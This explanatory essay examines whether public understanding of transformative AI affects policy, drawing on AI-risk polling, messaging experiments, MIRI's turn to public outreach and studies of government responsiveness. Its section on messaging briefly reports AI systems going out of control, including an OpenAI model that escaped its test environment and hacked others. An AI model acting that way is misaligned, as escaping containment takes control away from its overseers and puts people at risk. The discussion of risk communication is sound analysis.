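# Does public understanding of transformative AI matter, and how could a broad public influence the outcome?

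## What would it mean for the public to matter?

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016) used it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to explain which developments in AI the grantmaker Open Philanthropy cared about most. Comparing AI with the industrial revolution leaves a lot to judgment, so Karnofsky added more detailed criteria. AI would probably qualify if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that important. It would also probably qualify if it could perform, at close to the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. AI could also qualify by causing a change that large through surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other use.

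AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, that is, without far exceeding the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Karnofsky expected that a superintelligence would count as transformative, but a system that only sped up science, or only made it cheap to watch whole populations, might count too. Someone who has never thought about superintelligence but fears losing an accounting job may therefore already have a view about transformative AI.

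The definition is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be. Open Philanthropy itself found that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution".

Some researchers believe that transformative AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others expect great benefits, or more familiar harms. A fairly small group of insiders now makes the main decisions about how fast to build it and with what precautions. These insiders are the leaders and researchers of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models) and the officials and advisers with direct access to those decisions.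 Whether the public matters depends on whether, and how, everyone else's views change what the insiders do.

### Understanding, support, salience and mobilization

The term "public opinion" on AI covers four things that don't always occur together. Public understanding means knowing roughly what advanced AI is, what it may do and why experts disagree about it. Public support means being for or against a policy when asked, regardless of how much one knows about it. Salience is how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues, for example when they vote. Mobilization means acting on an opinion, for example by voting on the issue, protesting, boycotting or attending hearings.

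Public understanding of AI and support for regulating it can exist separately. Suppose a retired chemistry teacher has read a good deal on both sides of the AI debate and can explain why one researcher expects catastrophe and another does not. She has not decided whether she wants new laws, cares far more about her pension, and has never written to anyone about AI. Her neighbor tells a pollster that the government should slow AI down, but does not understand the debate, soon forgets the call, and does nothing more about it.

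An issue can be salient to people who barely understand it and haven't acted on it. A freelance illustrator whose commissions have dried up may think about AI more than about any other public question, yet have only a hazy idea of how the systems work, not know which law would help, and have done nothing so far but worry. People can also act on an issue that matters little to them. A student might go to a hearing about a data center because his roommate is driving there, sign the petition at the door, and lose interest within days. The council counts his signature even though the opinion behind it is his roommate's.

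The gaps between the four can be very wide. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, most people in the United States feel uncomfortable about where AI is heading, yet the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. A legislator learns little from a poll showing a large majority for regulation unless she also knows how many of those people will remember the issue on election day.

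### Five steps from opinion to outcome

For the views of ordinary people to affect transformative AI, five things have to happen:

1. People form a view.
2. They rank it high enough to act.
3. They act through some lever, such as a vote, a strike or a lawsuit.
4. Their action changes a decision by a company, a legislature, a court or some other body.
5. The decision changes how someone builds or uses AI.

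A route fails if any one step fails. Suppose a primary school needs a safe crossing. If the parents never notice how fast the cars go, they won't ask for one. If they notice but stay home to cook supper on the night of the council meeting, nothing happens. If they care enough to complain, but only to one another at the school gate, no councillor hears them. If forty of them go to the meeting, they may still lose the vote because the money has gone to a car park. And if they win, the council may paint the crossing 300 yards from where the children cross. The parents would then have formed a view, cared, acted and changed a decision without making the street any safer.

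Suppose each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, given that the one before it did. The whole route then works about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If one of the later steps has only a 5 percent chance, the figure drops to about 2 percent. Explaining AI so well that everyone forms a view would raise the first step to 100 percent, yet the whole route would still work less than 3 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, but improving a step that already works helps very little when another one almost always fails.

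In practice, the steps on this list don't always happen in order. A protest, the third step, can lead bystanders to form a new view, the first step. Officials may also respond before the public acts, as when a senator who expects angry voters changes course before an election. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of frontier AI worldwide, counts on something like this. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) reasoned that elected policymakers want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely the more the public calls for it.

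Campaigners can also bypass the public and persuade politicians directly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the campaign group ControlAI, whose team of three talked to parliamentarians and persuaded over a hundred of them, from different parties, to back AI safety measures publicly. The team had no mass movement behind it. The measures still had to become law and then change what companies build.

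People who have the same fear about AI disagree about which step is broken. In MIRI's *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* (2025), Rob Bensinger reported two reasons that MIRI staff gave for the race to build dangerous AI: too few people know of the danger, and some who do are afraid of looking silly if they speak. These are problems at the first and third steps. John Sherman, who heads the advocacy group AI Risk Network, told Transformer that the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them that they can make a difference, which puts the problem between the second and third steps. In its communications strategy, MIRI also worries about the end of the chain, where it fears legislators will weaken a strong bill into a compromise that has no effect.

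### Three answers in outline

One answer is that the public can decide the outcome. AI companies need customers, workers, investors and the tolerance of voters, so a large enough part of the public can stop or redirect them. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First made a version of this argument to Transformer, saying that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that the organized constituencies that show up will shape the law. McCoy expects experts who arrive without such allies to lose to the industry's money and influence.

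Others think that insiders decide, because a handful of companies build the systems, the subject is technical, events move quickly, and most people are occupied with other things. On this view, insiders manage public opinion or cite it to support what they already meant to do. People who accept this account can still disagree about whether insiders should hold that power. Some may welcome it because they think experts choose better than crowds, while others may be dismayed.

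On a more modest view, the public has a veto over some options and little say over the rest. Voters who dislike AI could do serious political damage to a senator who tries to exempt AI companies from liability. The same voters will have no opinion on whether a company should report a dangerous test result within three days or thirty, and insiders will settle that among themselves. The commentator Anton Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement, seems to hold a similar view. Leicht told Transformer that the strongest assets of people working on AI safety are their credibility as experts and most people's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

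A policy outcome can help show which of these three answers is right only when the public and insiders want different things. If the public is decisive, policy should move toward the majority view once enough people care. If insiders decide, policy should stay where they want it, whatever the polls show. If the public only sets limits, the options voters hate most should disappear once voters notice them, but insiders should still decide the details.

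### How the field turned from insiders to the public

People who worried about advanced AI spent most of the past quarter century talking to a narrow audience. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the oldest of their organizations, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system pursue goals that are good for people. From then on, its outreach went mostly to technical people who might do the research, according to its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024).

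Some of that quiet contact helped build the industry. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) traces how Yudkowsky influenced the investor Peter Thiel's early bets on AI, inspired a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind and helped connect the company with Thiel.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made the argument about existential risk from AI and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Transformer reports that the book also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, an effect that its readers in the field had not wanted. The court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports at least the broader point that fear of AI helped to start the company. Both men say they set it up in 2015 to develop advanced AI safely, and Musk testified that he wanted a counterweight to Google,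 according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026).

OpenAI's founding was weak evidence for avoiding the public in particular, though it looked like proof to the many in the field who already believed that attention was dangerous because it might set off a race toward superintelligence. The readers who responded by starting an AI company were rich and well connected, as were the people reached through private introductions.

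Advocates had other reasons for reticence. Explaining the subject to ordinary people seemed a poor use of time when a closed meeting or a long technical post could reach someone who drafted policy. Advocates also feared for their credibility, and some doubted that outsiders who accepted the argument would do anything useful. Nobody hid the arguments, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky both made them on popular podcasts, but the field made no organized attempt to win over a broad public.

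That began to change in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In March, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new AI models. His article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Hundreds of scientists and public figures, together with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, then signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others held protests, including one outside Meta's building in San Francisco that September. *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* is a debate about the use of such protests. Advocates of a pause argued that AI risk no longer sounded like science fiction, and that if they stayed silent, the companies would be the ones explaining it to the public.

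MIRI said it changed course because technical research was going too slowly to prevent a disaster, the new models were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and both policymakers and the public had been more receptive to its argument than it had foreseen. It had been scaling back its alignment research since late 2020, and by the end of 2024 it described its new focus as informing policymakers and the public and trying to mobilize a response (MIRI, 2024). Policymakers remained its main audience, though, and it chose not to invest in protests. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart argued in a footnote to the strategy update that research aimed at government advisers, regulators and decision makers in the AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

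In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their first book for a mass market. MIRI wanted the widest possible audience, and hoped that once public figures spoke openly about the danger, people who had discussed it quietly would do the same. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, in Astral Codex Ten, contrasts this strategy with that of the incrementalists, who favor gradual measures and think a moderate tone preserves access to industry, government and universities. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messaging and might rise up if someone put the case bluntly. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and the next month Soares spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest.

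## What does the public believe about advanced AI, and does explanation change it?

In 2026, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked US adults about the pace in September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64 percent answered "too fast," 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow." Results were similar in February, when 63 percent chose "too quickly" and 2 percent "too slowly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did.

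About 8 in 10 of AP-NORC's respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Both goals are easy to endorse, but in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

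People worry more about familiar harms from AI than about extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, which asked a national panel of adults to rate several risks from the growth of AI. Some 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of AI eliminating many jobs, 62 percent of people losing the ability to make decisions without it, and 54 percent of greater economic inequality. Human extinction ranked below all of these, but a third of adults (33 percent) still saw a high risk of it, including 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans. Although 57 percent thought AI was bad for society, respondents split almost evenly on whether it was good for them personally.

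Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults from September 16 to 18. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Yet most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries, so they preferred slowing AI development to stopping it.

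Republicans and Democrats seem to have agreed more in the spring than in the autumn. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. President Trump opposed slowing AI and called warnings about it a hoax, and some Republicans may have followed him. But YouGov and AP-NORC recruited respondents and worded the question differently, which could explain part of the gap between their results.

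Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI. In June 2026 the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported that the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Sweden was not included, but opinion there looks more like North America's. *Under ytan* ("Beneath the surface"), a 2026 survey by the Swedish think tank Futurion, found that only one in four Swedes was hopeful about what AI means for humanity's future. About half thought oversight of AI was inadequate, and one in ten thought it was sufficient.

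A year of heavy news coverage seems to have left Americans feeling no better informed about AI. In March 2026, 45 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about it, compared with 47 percent in April 2025. People judge their own knowledge badly, so these figures are weak evidence of how much they actually know.

### How the question shapes the answer

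The share of Americans who fear that AI will escape human control ranges from a third to more than four-fifths, depending on the question. Some of the best evidence comes from a single survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025, which the polling company Verasight published as *People worry AI could dominate humans* and *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*. The table compares its results with those of the ABC poll, a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October 2026, and a small survey in Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk).

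| Answer | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use" | US adults, 2025 (Verasight) | 85% |
| At least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans" | The same adults (Verasight) | 69% |
| Agree that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind | US voters, October 2026 (Reuters/Ipsos) | 62% |
| Very or extremely concerned about "AI dominating humans" | US adults, 2025 (Verasight) | 41% |
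| Name AI, unprompted, among three possible causes of human extinction | About 300 US adults, 2026 (Existential Risk Observatory) | 34% |
| See a high risk of human extinction from AI | US adults, October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | 33% |

The first two rows differ by 16 points even though the same people answered both questions in the same week. "Loss of human oversight" could describe a bank letting software refuse loans without anyone checking, while "dominating humans" may bring to mind a film about robots. The cut-off for counting someone as concerned matters even more. Verasight's 69 percent includes 28 percent who were only "somewhat" concerned, and without them the figure is 41 percent.

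The word "could" also helps explain why so many people agree with the Reuters/Ipsos statement. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand can agree that AI *could* endanger humankind, but probably wouldn't call the risk high. A legislator who reads that 62 percent of voters fear a catastrophe should therefore not assume that they all expect one.

Polls about slowing AI development get very different answers depending on how they mention China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly *even if* countries like China took the lead, and 43 percent chose the frontier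 while 35 percent chose responsibility. Fox presented competition with China as a reason to hurry, whereas Public First told respondents that caution could mean falling behind. Both questions are reasonable, but an AI company and a campaign for a pause could each cite the result that supports its position.

Polls that ask whether people are more excited or concerned about AI can give conflicting results. In June 2025, Pew found 50 percent of US adults more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10 percent more excited than concerned, according to New Space Economy's *New Poll* (2025). Later that year, Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reported slightly more people excited than concerned, 36 percent to 33. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a few months. Pew's question was about AI in daily life, and differences in wording and sampling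 probably account for most of the gap.

People who agree on a policy may want it for different reasons. When JUST Capital asked Americans who supported a pause what they most wanted it to address, 21 percent chose data privacy and security, 20 percent chose AI safety (including loss of control), and 16 percent chose the accuracy of AI's output. A majority for slowing down AI may therefore include people who would be satisfied by a good privacy law.

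People also worry more about AI's effects on society than about its effects on themselves. In August 2025, 71 percent of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53 percent feared the following June that they or someone in their household could lose a job to AI. The gap is wider in Sweden, where 57 percent worried about mass unemployment but only 29 percent of workers expected AI to have a large effect on their own job.

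How high people rank AI among other issues depends on the period they are asked about. When Futurion asked Swedes how big a problem each of 19 issues was *today*, AI came 15th, far below war and crime. Public First asked about the *next five years*, and just over a third of its respondents across 15 countries put AI among their top concerns, ahead of immigration and energy security. Many people seem to see AI as a future problem, which makes it easy to put off acting on it.

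### Is fear of extinction growing?

Unlike most pollsters, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, measures whether people connect AI with extinction on their own. Without mentioning AI, it asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts anyone who writes "AI," "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk, but considers "technology" too vague to count.

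In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, 7 percent did. The figure rose to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026. Each survey covered about 300 US adults whom the Observatory recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. If these were random samples, the latest rise of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 7 points. Awareness has probably risen, but it is unclear by how much. Users of a paid survey site may also follow technology more closely than other people do.

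The Observatory itself warns that some participants don't take the question seriously, and that the 34 percent means little on its own. The figure also doesn't measure fear, because someone asked for three ways the human race might end may add AI after nuclear war and an asteroid just to complete the list, without expecting any of them. Naming AI doesn't show that a person understands how it might cause extinction, either. Otto, who wrote up the December 2025 survey, still thought it unlikely that a majority would support regulation aimed specifically at extinction.

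The Observatory suspects that the latest rise came more from events than from argument. It points to faster progress in AI and a summer of widely reported incidents in which AI systems went out of control. If so, people may learn more about the danger from the news than from people trying to explain it.

There are good reasons to doubt a contrary figure that critics of extinction messaging often cite. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies and tries to shape public opinion on AI, reported that concern about loss of control fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years.

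Measuring such a fall requires asking the same question twice. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presents one survey, of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, and its announcement doesn't mention a fall among the main findings. The fieldwork took place in June 2025, so the 67 percent probably comes from a different survey. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of the foundation's staff and published four months after Seismic's report, describes concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60 percent and cites the Seismic survey as evidence.

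The 31-point fall that critics cite could result from a change of question or cut-off, even if nobody changed their mind. When Futurion repeated Seismic's study in Sweden, it asked how worried people were that AI would pursue its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, and counted those who were "extremely" or "moderately" worried. An earlier pollster who also counted the slightly worried would have reported a much higher figure. In Verasight's survey, moving the cut-off by one step lowered the result by 28 points.

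Reuters/Ipsos polls show no such collapse. In May 2023, 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Government Technology reported that 58 percent feared in August 2025 that AI could put the future of humankind at risk, and in October 2026 the figure was 62 percent of voters. The wording changed a little each time and the last poll covered only voters, so small differences between the results aren't meaningful. But the polls would very likely have shown a drop if concern had halved.

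The Seismic and Observatory results can't be compared directly either. Seismic measured how worried people were after someone had described the danger, while the Observatory measured whether they thought of it without prompting. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of people who thought of AI without prompting seems to have roughly doubled, while the number who worried about it when asked stayed about the same.

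### What explanation does

Some researchers and campaigners who work on bias, surveillance or job losses object to talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how concerned people were. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

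This is strong evidence against one version of the objection. People can evidently take on a new worry without dropping an old one, at least while they answer a survey. But respondents can say they are very concerned about every risk, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees can hold only so many hearings. Extinction could still crowd out other harms in news coverage and hearings, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't test.

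A much longer explanation also moved opinion, though less than one might expect. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They compared the answers of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

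The average estimate rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the 10 who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to weigh the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

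We can't infer from this event how an ordinary audience would react, because the attendees chose to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Their median estimate before the talk, assuming companies would go ahead unimpeded, was already around 50 percent. AI researchers gave a median of 5 percent in 2023 on a similar question without that assumption. Before the talk, 93 percent of attendees also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of US voters in 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The event had no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt they ought to give the speaker a higher number, even anonymously. They answered the second survey at the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

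Kestin and Soares did not measure understanding either. After about an hour, newcomers' confidence in their estimates had risen by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They may have understood the argument and its weaknesses, or they may have found Soares persuasive. To find out, someone would have to ask them to explain why many AI researchers disagree with him.

People who know more about AI aren't generally more frightened of it. *What does the public think about AI?*, an evidence review by the research organization GovAI, concluded that they are often more optimistic overall but sometimes more worried about particular risks or uses. Explanation can also reassure people. In two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI meant to benefit society. Whether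 a better-informed public will demand a halt, as some campaigners hope, depends on which explanations people hear, and companies will offer explanations too.

### Do concrete harms move people to act?

Many campaigners have concluded that they should talk about jobs and children and leave extinction for later. Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for this. They argue that people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They admit they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI. The 1983 television film *The Day After* did alarm Americans about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues think it succeeded because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War.

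They then tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, which stopped them from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

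The ranking is useful to anyone choosing an opening line, but it only compares the six themes with each other, so it can't show whether all of them, or none, would lead people to call their senator. Respondents chose between sentences and didn't have to sign, donate to or attend anything. The researchers' own focus groups also give a reason to doubt that the top theme, jobs, would lead to political action. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs may therefore lead a worried bookkeeper to enroll in an evening course instead of calling a senator.

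Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, ran a stronger test. Its trial, published in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Extinction again came last, but job losses did much worse than in the American ranking, so concrete harms evidently don't all motivate people equally.

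More than a quarter of the trial's participants also signed a petition for AI regulation. Signing goes well beyond saying they might, but the figure covers everyone in the trial, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign. Signing a petition already on the screen at the end of a survey is also much easier than finding a council meeting to attend.

Other research gives good reason not to assume that people who say they are willing to act will do so. In two experiments, chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 people on a range of subjects. The conversations raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behavior most. Anger was the one emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial, but a study of 24,785 Change.org petitions, reported by PsyPost, found that moral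 outrage helped petitions spread but didn't always get people to sign them.

Climate campaigners have come closer to testing what people do. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, in which researchers showed Facebook advertisements for local events to more than 350,000 users in three British cities. Some advertisements urged people to come, and others invited them politely. Researchers could run a similar trial for AI, counting how many people respond to an advertisement about jobs and how many to one about extinction, instead of asking people which message they find more compelling.

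Campaigners may be able to talk about both jobs and extinction. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence of messages worked with all four groups. The sequence began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally to catastrophe. The incident gives listeners a real event that connects present harms with future ones. Campaigners had no such event when Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages in 2025.

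The dial results record only people's reactions, and they come from a few small groups. There is fairly good evidence that extinction is a poor way to *begin* a conversation with the general public. There is much weaker evidence that talking about jobs or children gets more people to do something about advanced AI, and someone who does act after hearing about a chatbot and a lonely teenager may want only an age limit on chatbots.

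## Do governments do what most people want?

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Whether their opinion affects policy depends on responsiveness, which is how much policy changes because public opinion changes. A majority may also get the law it wants only because insiders wanted it too. Political scientists have tried since the 1960s to distinguish responsiveness from this kind of coincidence, mostly by studying American policy on subjects such as taxes, welfare and defense.

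### Why the studies disagree

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially for large, lasting shifts in opinion on salient issues. Opinion also seemed to affect policy more than policy affected opinion, though Page and Shapiro warned against concluding that American government was responsive in all cases.

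Twenty years later, most published research pointed the same way. In studies published in leading journals by 2003, public opinion had a substantial effect on policy and a larger one on salient issues. The effect remained strong after researchers accounted for the influence of interest groups, parties and elites.

Burstein (2024), in *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy*, reached a much bleaker conclusion. The review covered articles published between 2000 and 2020 in 68 political science and sociology journals that estimated the effects of both public opinion and advocacy (the work of interest groups, protest movements and similar organizations). Most often, neither influenced policy. This fits poorly with both the view that governments follow the majority and the view that they follow whoever lobbies hardest.

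Burstein doesn't know how far to trust this result, because the articles barely address whether their findings apply to policymaking in general. Better measures of opinion and advocacy might reveal a substantial effect, while a more representative choice of issues might confirm that there is little effect. Burstein had already noted in *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail* (2020) that many issues attract hardly any advocacy.

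The choice of issues probably explains much of the disagreement. Most researchers start with poll questions and then check what the government did. Pollsters tend to ask about matters in the news, so this method favors issues that voters have heard of. Barabas (2016), in *Democracy's Denominator*, started instead with hundreds of issues on the US national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found that public opinion was mostly unrelated to what happened. He also found that surveys often leave out the concrete options policymakers are considering. For example, a pollster may ask whether the government should regulate AI, but is unlikely to ask which agency should keep the test results.

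### Do average citizens have any influence of their own?

The most famous evidence that governments don't do what most people want comes from Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income ("average citizens") and at the 90th percentile ("economic elites"). They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the change happened within four years.

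Taken alone, support among average citizens predicted policy fairly well. Gilens and Page then ran a regression to estimate the influence of average citizens, elites and interest groups, each while holding the other two constant. The coefficient for average citizens, which measures how closely policy followed their views, fell from 0.64 to 0.03. The coefficient for elites fell only from 0.81 to 0.76, and the one for interest groups from 0.59 to 0.56. Average citizens seemed to get what they wanted only when richer people or organized groups wanted it too.

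It is hard to tell whether policy follows the views of average citizens or elites, because the two groups seldom want very different things. Across the 1,779 questions, their levels of support had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. Estimates of each group's influence therefore depend heavily on the few questions where they disagreed, and small errors in the data on those questions could change the result.

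One critic tested how serious this problem was by creating artificial data in which average citizens did have influence, with a true coefficient of about 0.4. In more than a fifth of the trials, a regression like the original still estimated their influence at roughly zero. The critic also found that average citizens got their preferred outcome in 47 percent of the 185 real cases in which they and elites were on opposite sides. Some of those wins may be due to inertia, since most proposed changes fail and average citizens were more likely than elites to want no change in these cases.

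Gilens and Page replied that correlated predictors violate no assumption of their method, that the artificial data didn't match the real data, contrary to the critic's claim, and that the critic's result wasn't caused by unreliability in their procedure. They are right on the first point, since correlation makes estimates less precise but doesn't make the method invalid. But a claim that most citizens have *no* influence needs a very precise estimate.

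Gilens also argued that the problem matters even though rich and middle-income people often agree. *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, his 2015 response to the political scientist Peter Enns, distinguishes having influence from getting one's way. People who get their way only because the powerful happen to want the same thing have no protection when the two disagree.

### How influence can vanish from the data

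Enns made a different criticism eleven years later. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) examines a method that Gilens used before the 2014 paper and that other researchers have copied. Because rich and poor people usually agree, Gilens kept only the policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Among the remaining 723 policies, those with more support from affluent people were more likely to become law. Support from people at the 10th income percentile seemed to make no difference.

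Enns traces this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each of two groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. The invented figures below show how this can happen. Each row describes 100 proposals.

| Who likes the proposals more | Support among poorer people | Support among affluent people | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent people | 30% | 50% | 30 of 100 |
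| Affluent people | 50% | 70% | 40 of 100 |
| Poorer people | 50% | 30% | 20 of 100 |
| Poorer people | 70% | 50% | 30 of 100 |

In both halves of the table, proposals with more support among poorer people become law more often. Among the proposals that affluent people like more, ten more become law when poorer people's support rises from 30 to 50 percent. Among the proposals that poorer people like more, a rise from 50 to 70 percent also adds ten.

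If we sort all 400 proposals by poorer people's support and ignore the first column, 30 percent become law whether that support is 30, 50, or 70 percent. At 50 percent support, for example, 60 of 200 do. Poorer people's opinions now seem irrelevant. If we sort by affluent people's support instead, the success rate rises from 20 to 30 to 40 percent.

This happens because proposals that affluent people like more succeed more often overall, and poorer people's support for those proposals tends to be low. The two effects cancel out. Something similar seems to have happened in the real data. When Enns adjusted for the higher success rate of these proposals, the estimate for the poorest group rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and that for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. Enns also simulated a country in which both groups had equal influence, and applying Gilens's method still showed no influence for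 the poor.

Other uses of the method give results that are hard to believe. Researchers who applied it to men and women concluded that American policy did not respond to women's preferences or even moved against them, although women are more than half the population and vote more often than men. Enns used the same method and found no sign that policy responded to Democrats or independents either.

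None of this proves that policy does respond to the poor, because two quite different legislatures could have produced exactly the four results in the table above. In one, legislators give both groups equal weight. A proposal's chance of becoming law is a quarter of poorer people's support plus a quarter of affluent people's, with 10 points added if affluent people like it more, perhaps because business tends to back such proposals. In the other, legislators ignore poorer people, and the chance is 5 points plus half of affluent people's support.

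Enns found the same ambiguity. In a simulation where policy followed only the affluent, his corrected method still produced a coefficient of 0.31 for the poor. He concludes that Gilens's data can't show whose views count.

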